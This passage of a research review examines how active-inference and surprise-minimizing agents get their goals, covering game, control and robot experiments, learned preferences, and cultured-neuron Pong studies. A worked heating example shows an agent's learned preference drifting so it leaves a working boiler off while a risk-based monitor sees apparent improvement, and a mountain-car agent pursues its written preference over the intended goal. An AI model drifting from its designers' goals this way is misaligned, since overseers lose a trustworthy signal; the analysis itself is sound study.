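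The team that built the agent also designed the games around single-colored objects that move smoothly and occasionally interact, which is the kind of world the agent's model assumes. The researchers also confirmed that, in the games where the baselines had seemed to do no better than chance, the baselines improve with more play. The result is therefore good evidence that the right built-in assumptions speed up learning, but much weaker evidence about the way the goal was written.

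The team also ran the agent without the information term. Its average score rose in eight of the ten games, although most of the gains were about the size of the variation between runs. The score rose from −68 to −7 in Cross but fell from 27 to 8 in Bounce. *AXIOM* explains that the term can draw the agent to informative situations that carry penalties, which is the kind of distraction Wei warned about.

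### Sparse rewards and the strength of the preference

Curiosity matters more when the reward gives no hint of where the goal is. *Planning with Expected Free Energy in Learned World Models* (Nuijten and de Vries, 2026) tests this on four standard control problems in which the reward is the same everywhere except close to the goal. The agent has to swing a pendulum upright, drive the underpowered mountain car up its hill, swing the tip of a two-jointed arm (the acrobot) above a line, and balance a pole on a moving cart.

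The researchers gave the agent the reward function and made the preferred probability of each observation proportional to exp(reward). The preferred probability of an observation at the goal was about 1,000 times that of one far away. The agent started with these preferences but had to learn how its actions changed the world, using neural networks that also tracked their own uncertainty. Its score combined the expected log preference with the expected information gain about the model. Unlike the risk term in the grid experiment, this score didn't measure how closely the whole forecast matched the prior, so a vague forecast raised it only through the expected information gain.

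The strongest baseline was PETS, a planner that uses several neural networks to predict what its actions will do. The researchers gave it a bonus for exploring where the networks disagreed, and they tuned the weight of the bonus for each problem. The table gives the share of time steps that each agent spent in the goal region in its tenth episode, averaged over ten runs:

| | Full agent | Without information terms | PETS with tuned bonus | Random actions |
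|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 75% | 0% | 27% | 3% |
| Mountain car | 38% | 0% | 33% | 32% |
| Acrobot | 21% | 0% | 13% | 3% |
| Cart-pole | 89% | 89% | 42% | 5% |

Two other reinforcement learning algorithms, MBPO and SAC, did worse than the tuned PETS on all four problems, though ten episodes are too few to expect SAC to learn much.

Without the information terms, the agent stayed near its starting point in three of the problems. It planned 40 steps ahead, and when the goal was further away than that, every plan looked equally good. The result resembles the dark-room problem, but here the agent stays put because it has no preference among the places it can foresee. On the cart-pole, random pushes often swing the pole through the upright position, so the agent came across the goal without curiosity. With a reward that rises steadily toward the goal, the agent without information terms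 solved both of the problems tested in all ten runs.

An information term that lowered the game-playing agent's score in Cross was indispensable on the pendulum. A designer deciding how much an agent should explore therefore needs to know how much guidance the reward already gives.

Nuijten and de Vries say their agent has no exploration weight, but they point out that the scale of the preference has the same effect. They varied this scale on three of the problems. The agent succeeded in every run at their chosen scale and when the information terms had as little as a tenth of the relative weight. When those terms had ten times the weight, it succeeded in only four of six runs on the pendulum and two of six on the cart-pole, because some agents kept exploring instead of holding the goal. One scale worked for all four problems, whereas the best bonus weight for PETS ranged from 0 to 10. The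 researchers expect the right scale to change on larger problems, because the information terms grow with the number of variables in the model and the preference does not.

The mountain car task also included a small case of goal misspecification. The researchers counted the car as successful anywhere at or beyond a line just below the hilltop, but the agent's preference was highest exactly at the line. Driving over the hilltop would have given a nearly perfect result, because the car would have rolled to the far edge of the track and stayed there. Instead, the agent followed its preference and tried to stop on the slope at the line, and its share of time in the goal region fell from 66 percent in the second episode to 38 percent in the tenth. A reinforcement learner with the same reward would have had the same incentive.

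### Goals given as pictures and places

A designer may find it easier to show a robot the desired result than to score every outcome. Fujii and Murata (2025), in *Real-World Robot Control by Deep Active Inference*, gave a physical robot arm a camera image of how the table should look. The preference prior is a bell curve centered on that image, so a forecast scores worse as the squared difference between its pixels and the goal's grows. The robot learned from demonstrations in which people steered the arm to move balls and a pot lid. It then chose among 64 learned movements by forecasting the result of each.

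The robot succeeded in 70.7 percent of 164 trials. The baseline, a diffusion policy that learned to produce movements directly from the demonstrations and a goal image, succeeded in 24.4 percent. In most of the robot's failures, as in the grid, the preference was correct but the agent was wrong about what its actions would do. In some trials it closed its gripper on nothing and carried out the rest of the movement, because its model had predicted that the ball would end up in the right place.

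Fujii and Murata also tested whether the robot would look for missing information. They put a blue ball in a pan and closed the lid of a pot that might contain a red ball. When they gave the preference high precision, the robot moved the blue ball to match the picture. When they lowered the precision by a factor of a million, the robot opened the lid to look inside. They acknowledge that a person has to set the precision, and they did not test whether looking inside helped the robot finish a task.

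On a simulated benchmark called CALVIN, the method had a slightly higher overall success rate than the baseline, 37.5 percent against 34.8. It succeeded in 93.8 percent of the drawer tasks but never switched a lightbulb on or off, which the baseline did 52.6 percent of the time. The paper does not explain this. The way the goal was written may have contributed, because a lit bulb changes only a few pixels and a squared difference weights those pixels the same as any others, whereas a person would immediately see that the bulb was the goal.

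Another VERSES system is given its goal as a list of objects with their present and desired positions. In *Mobile Manipulation with Active Inference for Long-Horizon Rearrangement Tasks*, Pezzato, Çatal and colleagues (2025) built a simulated household robot for the Habitat benchmark. Its three tasks are to put away five objects, to move groceries into and out of a refrigerator, and to take a bowl from a closed drawer and an apple from a closed refrigerator and put both on a table.

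The robot's control system has several levels, and an action chosen at one level becomes a preference for the level below. The top level might choose to pick up the bowl, which gives a lower level a position to reach, and the lowest level turns that position into movements of the wheels and joints. The system produces many of the intermediate goals that the designers of the grid agents had to write by hand. If a grasp fails, the robot tries another direction of approach. Pezzato and colleagues report that it outperformed the best earlier methods on all three tasks without prior training.

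The designers still supplied much of the structure. They divided each task into a sequence of subgoals and defined the categories that the top level uses, such as "at the pick location". A standard route-finding algorithm, which is not part of active inference, plans the robot's path through the house. The robot's success shows that a designer can pass a goal down through a hierarchy of preferences, but not that the robot could work out the right subgoals for an unfamiliar request.

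### From benchmark tasks to open environments

Researchers can't yet rank these systems because each team used its own tasks and baselines. *JAXbounce* (2026), which introduces a Pong-like test environment, attributes a research gap in continuous-state active inference mainly to the lack of a unifying benchmark.

The larger obstacle to drawing conclusions about capable agents is that the experimenters can define and measure the result of every one of these tasks, such as whether a ball is in the pan. The experiments therefore test whether an agent achieves a stated goal, but rarely whether that goal matches what its designers wanted. The mountain car experiment revealed such a mismatch by accident, and the researchers noticed it because they had a separate measure of success. In an open environment, such as a business or a household, a designer may have no measure more trustworthy than the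 preference itself.

These agents also had few ways to satisfy a badly written preference. The game-playing agent could move its character but could not change how the game reported its score, and the robot arm could choose only among movements it had learned from people. A more capable agent would have more options, including some its designers had not thought of. Good behavior in an agent with 64 movements is therefore weak evidence of how an agent with millions would behave given the same preference.

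Open environments would also be harder for the agents to predict, and poor predictions caused several of the failures even in these small tasks. When Nuijten and de Vries placed walls close to the cart, neither their agent nor any baseline succeeded in any of six runs, because their smooth model could not represent a collision. They call their results a proof of concept and do not claim that their method scales. Fujii and Murata found that their model sometimes predicted red balls in a scene that contained only a blue one, after movements that nobody had demonstrated in that situation. An agent that works among people would constantly meet unfamiliar situations, and its designers could not anticipate them all or write a preference for each.

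## Simulated agents that acquire preferences from experience or from people

Torresan and colleagues' grid agents had preferences written by their designers. A designer who can't write a preference for every situation could instead let the agent acquire its preferences from its own past or from a record of someone else's behavior. The designer then chooses a learning rule and a source of data, and has to consider whether they will lead the agent to prefer what the designer wanted.

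### Surprise minimization in an unstable world

The simplest approach has no separate preference. *SMiRL* (Berseth, Geng and colleagues, 2019) trains agents to seek states like those they have already been in. Each agent starts an episode with an almost blank model of which states are likely. After each action, it receives a reward equal to the logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the new state, which is the negative of the surprise. The agent then adds that state to the model. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains the agent to maximize its total reward over the episode. The agent also sees the model's current parameters, because the same state can earn different rewards depending on what came before.

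In Tetris, for example, a simple model can keep a separate probability for each cell of the board. If a cell has been empty in 19 of the 20 frames so far, the agent receives a reward of ln 0.95 = −0.05 when the cell is empty again and ln 0.05 = −3.0 when it is filled. A pile that climbs up the board lowers the reward for many cells at once, so the agent has a reason to clear rows even though it gets no explicit reward for clearing them.

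By the end of training, the agent played Tetris almost perfectly and matched an agent trained on the game's reward. That reward was −1 for losing and 0 otherwise, so it gave little guidance from move to move, whereas surprise changed with every piece. In two scenarios from the video game Doom, agents trained to minimize surprise learned to dodge fireballs. A simulated humanoid learned to brace itself at the edge of a cliff, and to stay on a pedestal while the simulation pushed it and threw objects at it. Agents trained to seek novelty did badly on the same tasks. They built increasingly varied piles in Tetris and made the humanoid jump off the cliff.

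Berseth and colleagues chose these worlds because they are unstable, meaning that they keep changing whether or not the agent does anything purposeful. To measure instability, they compared the entropy of the states that trained agents visited with the entropy of the states that a random agent visited:

| | Surprise minimizer minus random | Novelty seeker minus random |
|---|---|---|
| Doom (*DefendTheLine*) | −43.1 | −0.3 |
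| Tetris | −11.9 | +1.5 |
| Berzerk | −2.9 | +17.2 |

In Tetris, random play produces almost as much variety as deliberate novelty seeking, and an agent needs skill to produce less. In the Atari game Berzerk, an agent needs skill to produce more variety. For this reason, the researchers expected their method to do poorly on most Atari games.

Later experiments showed how surprise minimization fails in a static environment. *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues, 2024) reports that a surprise-minimizing agent learned to stand still in a maze where nothing moved, as expected from the dark-room argument. On a map full of randomly moving butterflies, an agent with the same objective learned to catch them, because fewer butterflies meant fewer changes.

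However, an unstable environment isn't enough to make the behavior useful. By the measure above, Space Invaders is nearly as unstable as Tetris, but the surprise minimizer scored poorly on it when Fickinger, Jaques and colleagues tested it in *Explore and Control with Adversarial Surprise* (2021). They attribute the poor score to the agent hiding from enemies, which it can't do in Tetris. The method produces the behavior a designer wants only if that behavior is also the easiest way to make the world predictable.

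The designer can still influence the agent somewhat by choosing what its model covers. Berseth and colleagues note that including or excluding a type of observation changes what surprises the agent, and they suggest designing tasks this way. A surprise minimizer that modeled only the office's temperature would have a reason to keep it steady, but at whatever level the agent had mostly experienced so far, whether 21 degrees or 12.

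To get a particular result, the researchers loaded desired states into the model before the episode began. They gave one Tetris agent a board with a box pattern and another a checkerboard, and each agent built a similar pattern. For a humanoid learning to walk with a task reward, they loaded eight 256-step recordings of walking, and the humanoid learned faster and fell less. A model loaded this way is close to a preference prior, but the agent keeps adding its own states, so the designer's examples have less influence as the episode goes on.

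### Switching between seeking and avoiding surprise

An agent needs to seek surprise in the maze but avoid it in Tetris, so Hugessen and colleagues built one that chooses between the two at the start of each episode. It chooses with a bandit algorithm, which learns by trial which of several options scores best. The score is the percentage difference, in either direction, between the entropy of the states visited in the episode and that of a random agent. If the random agent's entropy is 10, an episode with an entropy of 4 scores 60 percent and one with 13 scores 30 percent. The agent therefore settles on whichever option moves entropy further from the random agent's level.

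The agent learned to seek surprise in the maze, where it found the goal, and to avoid surprise in Tetris. On a large butterfly map it also learned to avoid surprise and caught more than half of the butterflies without any reward for catching them. On a small map, dodging butterflies changed the entropy about as much as catching them, and the agent settled on seeking surprise, which leads to dodging. The feedback measures how much the agent can influence its surroundings, but not whether anyone wants that influence. In simplified versions of Seaquest, Space Invaders and Asterix, even an agent trained on the game's score had about the same entropy as a random one, so controlling entropy was a poor guide to playing well.

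Fickinger and colleagues had two policies take turns controlling one agent. The Control policy earns reward for unsurprising observations during its turn. The Explore policy earns the negative of that reward, so it does better when it leaves the agent somewhere surprising. The researchers tested the pair in a world of four rooms, some empty and some with flashing lights. A surprise minimizer on its own stayed in the empty rooms or turned to face a wall, and a novelty seeker got stuck watching the lights. The pair visited all four rooms during training. Control first learned to retreat to a dark room, and Explore learned to go back to the lights. Control then learned to lock the door to make going back harder.

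Fickinger and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, this game takes the agent to within a fixed number of steps of every state. Two of these assumptions are that no two states ever produce the same observation and that the agent can always reach a dark room in exactly that number of steps. The proof therefore depends on dark rooms, even though they trap a lone surprise minimizer. Because Control can always escape from noise, Explore gains nothing by leading the agent to flashing lights and has to find new places instead.

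The pair outscored the surprise minimizer and three other methods in three of four Atari games, without having trained on game scores. Fickinger and colleagues acknowledge there is no reason to expect this in arbitrary tasks. Games suit the method because progress usually means reaching new places, and dying brings an unexpected jump back to the start. Results for the same game can also differ between studies. In these tests, the plain surprise minimizer's best game was Freeway, in which a chicken crosses a busy road. Hugessen and colleagues, who used a different learning algorithm, report that the surprise minimizer scored zero in that game.

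### Preferences learned from the agent's own history

A planning agent that minimizes expected free energy can learn its preferences while keeping them in a separate table. It stores a count c(o) for each outcome o, and after each observation it adds a fixed amount α, the learning rate, to the count for what it observed. The preferred probabilities are the counts divided by their total:

P\*(o) = c(o) / Σ c(o′)

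The counts are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over probability tables. The agent uses the rule's result to decide what to aim for, though the same rule would also be a sensible way to learn a forecast.

Sajid and colleagues had agents learn their preferences from experience in their 2019 comparison of active inference with reinforcement learning. The world was a frozen lake of nine cells containing a hole and a Frisbee, and an agent that reached either one stayed there. The agent counted the positive, negative and neutral scores it observed, starting each count at 1. If each observation adds α = 1 to its count, a single negative score raises the agent's preferred probability for negative scores from 1/3 to 1/2. Agents came to prefer whichever they repeatedly reached, the hole or the Frisbee. An agent that also had to learn which observations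 went with which states was at first drawn to every cell by curiosity, but after five episodes it went straight to the hole.

Sajid and colleagues don't consider this a failure, because in their view an active inference agent succeeds if it learns and maintains a consistent set of behaviors. They describe the agent as having learned that it is "the sort of creature that enjoys spending time in holes". They accept that such "ulterior motives" are undesirable when the aim is to solve a problem somebody has specified.

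*Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning* (Sajid, Tigas and colleagues, 2021) extends the idea to agents that see images, in a version called Pepper. The researchers first trained a neural network to model the world, then fixed its weights so that only the preferences could change. The agent played 50 episodes on a larger frozen lake without rewards and updated its counts after each one. The researchers varied how often the map changed and measured exploration by the distance between the agent's paths in different episodes.

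When the agents learned preferences over hidden states, exploration rose and then fell as the map changed more often. On a map that never changed, each agent's preferences became concentrated on a few states, and the agent stayed in one small patch. When the map changed every 20 steps, the preferences remained spread out and the agents explored the most. When it changed at every step, each agent came to prefer two locations and went to one of them, depending on where it started.

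The researchers present this trade-off as useful because an agent explores while its world is uncertain and satisfies its preferences once the world becomes predictable. For a designer, though, it means the environment determines how much the agent explores. Also, on the unchanging map, the only advantage of the patch where an agent settled was that the agent had been there before.

Frequency had a similar effect when the agents learned preferences over types of tile. Neutral tiles covered most of the map, so they had the highest counts, although some agents preferred the tiles marked as subgoals. In a three-dimensional room with colored floor tiles and gray walls, the agents came to prefer looking at the walls, and an agent that started next to a wall stayed there. Their scores included a term for information gain, which is supposed to make an agent leave a dark room. But the counts for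 gray built up quickly, and the frozen model already predicted the room well, so the agents had little left to learn.

Sajid and colleagues warn that giving up the reward also gives up "the only clear communication channel" through which a designer can control the agent. They advise against using Pepper where such control matters, as in self-driving cars, unless somebody first establishes precise preferences under supervision.

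### Preferences learned from demonstrations

Demonstrations restore some of that control, because the designer chooses whom the agent should learn from. Shin, Kim and Hwang (2021), in *Prior Preference Learning from Experts*, trained a neural network on 5,000 pairs of consecutive observations from an expert. Given the current observation, the network assigns a probability to each observation that the expert might see next. These probabilities become the preference prior, and the agent's reward at each step is

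R = ln P\*(next observation | current observation) + information gain

Shin and colleagues show that expected free energy can serve as the negative of a value function, which reinforcement learners use to estimate future reward. An agent that minimizes expected free energy can therefore learn with ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms.

The learned preference depends on the current observation, so it can favor a detour. It favors backing the mountain car up to gather speed whenever the expert would have done so, while a fixed preference for the hilltop penalizes this. In the experiments, agents with a fixed preference learned very little on the mountain car and learned the cart-pole more slowly than agents with the expert's preference. The information term made little difference on any of the problems.

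The method is closely related to inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward function that explains an expert's behavior. Many reward functions fit the same behavior, including one that is zero everywhere. Shin and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by assuming that the agent should prefer to see whatever the expert usually sees next. Their agent did better than maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, an established method, on both the mountain car and the cart-pole. Behavioral cloning, which copies the expert's actions, did about as well as their agent on the mountain car and better on the cart-pole.

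The assumption fails when an expert tolerates conditions it doesn't prefer. Suppose a household wants 21 degrees but has a boiler that can't heat the rooms above 17. The temperature records show a steady 17 degrees, so an agent that learned from them would aim for 17 even after the household bought a better boiler. An inverse reinforcement learner with a model of the old boiler could infer that the household wanted more heat, because the boiler always ran at full power. The experts in these experiments were trained reinforcement learners from a public collection, not people, so the preferences ultimately derived from rewards that somebody had written.

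A more recent system needs far fewer demonstrations but keeps a reward. Nguyen, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Neurorobot Policy under Limited Demonstration Data through Preference Regret*, gave a robot five demonstrations of each task. The robot learns to predict a preferred trajectory, which is the series of states that a successful attempt would pass through. It learns this from the demonstrations and from its own successful attempts. It then compares the reward it predicts for its own plan with the reward it predicts for the preferred trajectory, and the shortfall is its "preference regret". Leaving aside a small bonus for varied states, its score at each step is

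predicted reward − (reward on the preferred trajectory − predicted reward)

If the demonstrations are poor and the robot finds a better way, the regret becomes negative and raises the score, so the robot doesn't have to imitate them.

This robot matched or beat all six baselines on each of 32 simulated tasks, such as opening drawers and pressing buttons. It succeeded at least 95 percent of the time on 23 tasks, compared with 12 for the strongest baseline, the DreamerV3 algorithm with behavioral cloning added. It inserted a peg into a hole only 8 percent of the time. On a physical arm that had to reach for a target, it succeeded 34 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent for the next best method, a difference well within the variation between runs. The experiments support using learned preferences to aid training, but they don't show that a robot could do without a designer's goal, because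 the task reward still determines what it learns to pursue.

### Coming to want what it gets

An agent with a fixed preference can reduce risk only by acting, but one that learns its preferences from its own history can also reduce it by letting those preferences move toward the outcomes it experiences. Junker and colleagues warned of this in the debate over desires, and a two-outcome example shows how it could happen.

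Suppose an agent observes only whether a room is warm or cold. If it heats the room, the reading is warm 90 percent of the time, and if it leaves the heating off, 10 percent. The designer gives warm a starting count of 9 and cold a starting count of 1, so the preferred probability of a warm reading is 0.9. Each new reading adds 1 to its count. Then the boiler breaks, and every reading is cold until somebody repairs it. The table shows how the agent would score its two plans after the repair, assuming that it knows the boiler works again:

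| Cold readings before the repair | Preferred probability of warm | Risk if it heats | Risk if it leaves the heating off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0 | 1.76 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.18 | 0.65 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 20 | 0.30 | 0.79 | 0.12 |

After more than eight cold readings, the agent prefers to leave a working boiler off. Nine out of ten readings are then cold, which pushes the agent's preferred probability of warmth further down, toward 0.1, and the risk of leaving the heating off toward zero. Anyone monitoring the agent by its risk would see an improvement while the agent was losing the designer's goal.

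This can happen without a breakdown. If the boiler can produce warm readings at most 40 percent of the time, the agent will keep heating, but its preferred probability of warmth will settle at 0.4 and its risk at zero. If the owner then offers it a stronger boiler that would produce warm readings 90 percent of the time, the agent will assign the new boiler a risk of 0.55 and keep the old one. The agent resembles the poor woman in the dark-room debate who should refuse a winning lottery ticket.

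### Keeping a learned preference in place

Larger starting counts delay the drift, as they did for the agent that tallied dark moments, but they also slow the preference learning that the designer wants. If the counts start at 900 and 100 and the household decides it likes a cooler room, the agent will take 100 times as many readings to adjust.

Freezing part of the prior stops that part from drifting. The designer could fix the preference for warmth and let the agent learn only which rooms people use in the evening. But the designer must then write the frozen preferences by hand, and any mistake in them stays until somebody corrects it. If a neural network defines the states, freezing the preferred probabilities may not be enough, because further training could change what a state stands for. Pepper freezes the network as well, but this prevents the agent from improving its model when the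 world changes.

An agent can also forget its learned preferences, as in a variant of Pepper in which Sajid and colleagues discarded them every five episodes. Even on an unchanging map, agents no longer became permanently attached to one patch, but they kept exploring and never formed a lasting preference. If the heating agent discarded old counts in this way, it would eventually forget the breakdown, but also the designer's original 9 and 1. Berseth and colleagues similarly start a fresh model of past states in each episode, which limits any drift to one episode. But a household robot that runs for years has no natural episodes, and they describe minimizing surprise over such long periods as an unsolved challenge.

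Learning only from approved examples keeps an agent from coming to prefer whatever happens to it. In Shin and colleagues' method, the preference comes from the expert's data and stays fixed while the agent learns to act, so bad outcomes can't alter it, but it also can't adjust when people want something different. Nguyen and colleagues' robot keeps updating its preferences, but only from successful attempts, so a failed grasp doesn't teach it to prefer failing. This requires a criterion for success that doesn't depend on the preferences, which in these experiments came from the task as its designers had defined it.

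## Experiments on cultured neurons given predictable and unpredictable feedback

Researchers can read a simulated agent's preferences from a table, even when the agent has learned them itself, but they can't do this with living neurons in a dish. Several teams have still tried to give neurons a goal, and one of them relied on the free energy principle. If neurons act to reduce surprise, as the principle proposes, an experimenter shouldn't need to write a preference into them. Following unwanted behavior with unpredictable stimulation should be enough to teach them to avoid that behavior.

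### Pong on a chip

*In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues, 2022) reports a test of this idea using a system called DishBrain. Several of the researchers worked at Cortical Labs, a Melbourne company that now sells computers containing living neurons, and Friston was a co-author. The team grew cultures of cortical neurons, some from mouse embryos and others from human stem cells, in a layer on a chip whose electrodes could both stimulate the cells and record their activity. A computer ran a simplified version of the video game Pong with one paddle and a ball that bounced off the walls.

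Eight electrodes in one region of the chip delivered information about the ball. The choice of electrode indicated where the ball was relative to the paddle, and the pulse rate rose as the ball approached, from 4 pulses a second at the far wall to 40 at the paddle's wall.

Every 10 milliseconds, the software counted spikes, the brief electrical signals that neurons fire, in two other regions. More activity in one region moved the paddle up, and more in the other moved it down. The software scaled the two counts to correct for differences in the regions' natural activity. It contained no machine learning, so any learning had to take place in the cells.

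The culture received one of two signals, depending on whether the paddle met the ball:

| | After a hit | After a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Pulse rate | 100 Hz | 5 Hz |
| Duration | 0.1 seconds | 4 seconds |
| Voltage | 75 millivolts | 150 millivolts |
| Electrodes | All eight at once | Chosen at random |
| Timing | Regular | Random |
| What came next | The game continued | A 4-second pause, then a new ball in a random direction |

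The main experiment had 399 sessions of 20 minutes. Human cultures played in 138 of them and mouse cultures in 101. The other 160 were controls: 80 with chips that held only nutrient fluid, 42 in which cultures moved the paddle without receiving any stimulation, and 38 in which random numbers moved it.

Kagan and colleagues compared the first five minutes of each session with the last 15. Only the human and mouse cultures improved, and in the later period both had longer rallies on average than every control group. The cultures also missed the opening ball less often than at the start. The software control moved its paddle more than the cultures did but played no better, so extra movement doesn't explain the result.

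The human cultures finished slightly ahead of the mouse cultures, but they had started with shorter rallies than the mouse cultures, the empty chips and the software control. Part of their improvement was therefore recovery from a poor start. Their advantage was also less clear in the number of rallies with more than three hits. In the later period, they had more of these than the software control, but not significantly more than the empty chips or the unstimulated cultures.

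Because the same chip stimulates and records, the software could count its own pulses as neural activity. In a pilot study, the team found that its method for ignoring those pulses was failing, so they switched to discarding the motor readings whenever the software sent a pulse. With the new method, neither empty chips nor chips covered in electrically inactive kidney cells improved during play.

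The 239 sessions of play came from only 20 cultures, so the evidence is weaker than the number of sessions suggests. Kagan and colleagues did not randomize the experiments, and the people running them knew which condition they were testing. Over several days of testing, the researchers found no robust improvement from one session to the next, and the cultures appeared to relearn the game each time.

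### Silence after a miss

In a follow-up of 486 sessions, the team tested how much the feedback mattered. Each culture played three sessions a day for three days under one of three conditions. Some cultures received the original signals. For others, the software replaced the noise after a miss with an equally long period without any stimulation, then served a new ball in a random direction. The rest received no feedback, and when they missed, the ball bounced off the wall behind the paddle and play continued.

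Only the cultures given the original signals improved significantly over a session. In the last 15 minutes they had the longest rallies relative to their own unstimulated play. The cultures given silence came next, and those without feedback came last.

The result for silence is relevant to the dark-room argument. If the neurons simply preferred quiet, silence after a miss would have rewarded missing, and these cultures should have played worse than the ones without feedback. They played better, so a simple preference for quiet is unlikely. But they didn't improve significantly during the session, so the result is weak evidence that they learned from silence.

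Kagan and colleagues explain the ranking by how the ball restarts. After a miss followed by silence, the ball restarts in a random direction, whereas after a hit it continues on a course that the culture could in principle predict. A miss therefore leads to more uncertainty than a hit even without random stimulation, which adds still more. On this account, the cultures learned most when the consequences of a miss were least predictable.

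The ranking has other possible explanations. Silence is a noticeable interruption, while a ball that keeps bouncing gives the culture little sign that it has missed. A learner that needed only some noticeable consequence, predictable or not, could therefore do better with silence than without feedback. The ball's path also differed, which could have changed how often the paddle met it by chance. The silent condition removed both the regular signal after hits and the noise after misses, so the comparison can't show whether the noise, the regular signal or the combination produced the improvement in the original condition.

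### An awkward measure of surprise

The researchers also looked for surprise in the recordings. They could not calculate it directly, because nobody knows what probabilities a culture gives to its inputs, or whether it has anything like a generative model. As a substitute, they measured how variable the neurons' own firing was. They divided the chip into 18 areas and the recording into periods of 100 milliseconds. If neurons in an area fired in a fraction p of these periods, the entropy was

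H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This quantity is zero when firing never or always occurs, and it reaches its maximum of 1 when p is one half.

Some results fitted the theory. Entropy was lower during play than at rest, and it rose after the random stimulation that followed a miss. But cultures at rest received no stimulation, so the lower entropy during play could come from stimulation rather than from successful prediction.

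The results for silence were harder to explain, because when the researchers divided entropy by the number of spikes to allow for differences in activity, it was even higher after silence than after noise. If this measure captured the surprise that drives learning, the cultures given silence should have learned at least as much as those given noise. Kagan and colleagues reply that the variability of a culture's activity need not match the unpredictability of its input, and that a rise in entropy may not give the same impetus to learn. They describe their findings as supportive but "not conclusive", and call for further work with an explicit generative model.

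Dividing by the number of spikes may have caused part of the problem. If an area fires in 30 percent of periods, its entropy is 0.88, or 2.9 per unit of activity. If it fires in 10 percent, its entropy falls to 0.47, but its entropy per unit of activity rises to 4.7. A culture that became quieter when stimulation stopped would therefore score higher on the adjusted measure even without any surprise. This makes the entropy results weak evidence either for or against the free energy principle.

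### Whether unpredictable stimulation works as punishment

Scientific American's *Human neurons on a chip learned to play Doom* sums up the method as "chaos was punishment, and order was reward." In psychology, a punishment is a consequence that makes the behavior before it less frequent, whether or not it hurts. Brett Kagan, the chief scientific officer of Cortical Labs, describes the random signals in roughly this way in the article. He argues that cells have to learn to avoid a signal they cannot predict, because that is the only way to make their environment predictable.

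The Pong experiment supports the more modest conclusion that the two signals together changed how the cultures played. The signals differed in rate, duration, voltage and location as well as in predictability, and any of these differences could have contributed to the change.

Kagan and colleagues suggest that the effect could arise from synaptic plasticity, the change in the strength of connections between neurons. Rapid, regular pulses after a hit might stabilize the connections that had just been active, because high firing rates are known to strengthen connections. Random pulses after a miss might disrupt the connections that had led to it. Over time the culture would repeat the activity that came before hits. They suggest that this may be how neurons minimize free energy, so they do not treat it as a rival explanation. But this mechanism would work just as well if the hit signal strengthened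 connections because of its pulse rate and the culture predicted nothing.

Older experiments suggest that random stimulation does not always act as punishment, since it can help a network keep what it has learned as well as disrupt it. *Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction* (Yaron, Zhang et al., 2025) reviews two decades of work in which cultures controlled simulated animals, aircraft and robots. In one study, random background stimulation stabilized connections after training and kept spontaneous bursts of activity from disrupting what the network had learned. Researchers later combined such stimulation with patterned training signals to teach cultures to guide a simulated animal toward a target. In another experiment, a rapid train of pulses reinforced successful movements by a virtual robot, much like the signal after a hit in Pong.

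The same review describes work by Masumori and colleagues in which networks changed their behavior to avoid stimulation. Such avoidance could explain why the Pong cultures learned to avoid misses, since each miss was followed by four seconds of pulses at double the usual voltage. But if the cultures were only avoiding stimulation, they should have come to favor misses when a miss was followed by silence, and they showed no sign of this in the follow-up experiment.

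There is better evidence that neurons in a dish are sensitive to predictability. Yaron and colleagues describe experiments in which a pulse that broke a repeating pattern produced a stronger response than the same pulse within a pattern. Control conditions showed that fatigue from repetition could not fully explain the difference. The free energy account requires a stronger response to unexpected input, among other things, but this result doesn't show that the cells act to avoid such input.

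An experiment could test predictability alone by giving some cultures the same irregular four-second recording after every miss and giving others a freshly randomized one. The two signals could have the same rate, duration, voltage and mix of electrodes, but only the repeated one could become predictable. If cultures learned more from the randomized signal, that would support the free energy account, and a simple plasticity account could not easily explain it. Swapping the two original signals would be less informative, because a culture that then learned to miss might be seeking predictable input or might be strengthening whatever came before the rapid pulses.

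Other researchers have adopted both the signals and the interpretation. In *Evaluating Encoding Strategies for Closed-Loop Classification in Biological Neural Networks*, Schottlender, Volkova and colleagues (2026) call the signals "reward" and "punishment" and cite the free energy principle to justify the choice. They stimulated a culture at 100 Hz for 0.1 seconds when it classified a handwritten digit correctly and at 5 Hz for 4 seconds when it did not, using the same current for both. They describe the 5 Hz signal as unpredictable because neurons typically operate at a much higher frequency. But a slow signal can be regular, and their specification lists no random element.

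Their results give little reason to think that the culture reliably learns from the feedback. They first trained software to recognize the culture's responses to the digits 0 and 1, and then tested the culture with feedback. Accuracy rose with feedback for only one of five ways of encoding and reading the digits, from 91.9 to 95.6 percent. It fell for the other four, in one case from 85.9 to 62.1 percent. These figures come from the best sessions with a single culture, and the successful method had 55 sessions while the others had between one and seven. With four digits instead of two, accuracy was 50.6 percent.

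### The dispute over "sentience" and "intelligence"

The title of the Pong paper says that the neurons "exhibit sentience". *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023), a letter with 30 signatories, challenged the paper's central claim that a single layer of cultured neurons can display "intelligent and sentient behavior", and argued that the widespread negative reaction among scientists was legitimate. When the Pong study appeared, the Science Media Centre, which collects expert comments for journalists, published a milder version of the same criticism, which welcomed the work but described the results as "simple (albeit interesting and scientifically important) circuit responses".

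Kagan, Razi and colleagues (2023), in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience*, answered that they had meant sentience in a technical, "deflationary" sense. Their original paper defined it as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. They compared this with the technical use of "surprise" and "belief" in the same literature. They also noted that researchers have proposed at least 71 definitions of intelligence and that their usage fits many of them. They conceded that their introduction had omitted relevant earlier work and recommended that future papers include glossaries.

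The reply shows that the claim of sentience was narrower than it sounded. But the definition is so broad that it might also cover a thermostat that learns how its house heats up, so readers learn little about what the neurons did from hearing them called sentient. Whether the neurons learned to play Pong depends on the rallies and the control conditions, however either side defines sentience.

In *Playing Brains*, Milford, Shaw and Starke (2023) argue that, on the scientific assumptions of DishBrain's makers, the design may risk creating artificial suffering, and they recommend caution. Kagan told Scientific American in 2022 that the cultures show no signs of consciousness. He has since compared asking whether the neurons like playing Doom to asking whether a computer likes its reward function. The experiments can't settle whether the cultures suffer, because a signal can change behavior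 without being experienced as unpleasant.

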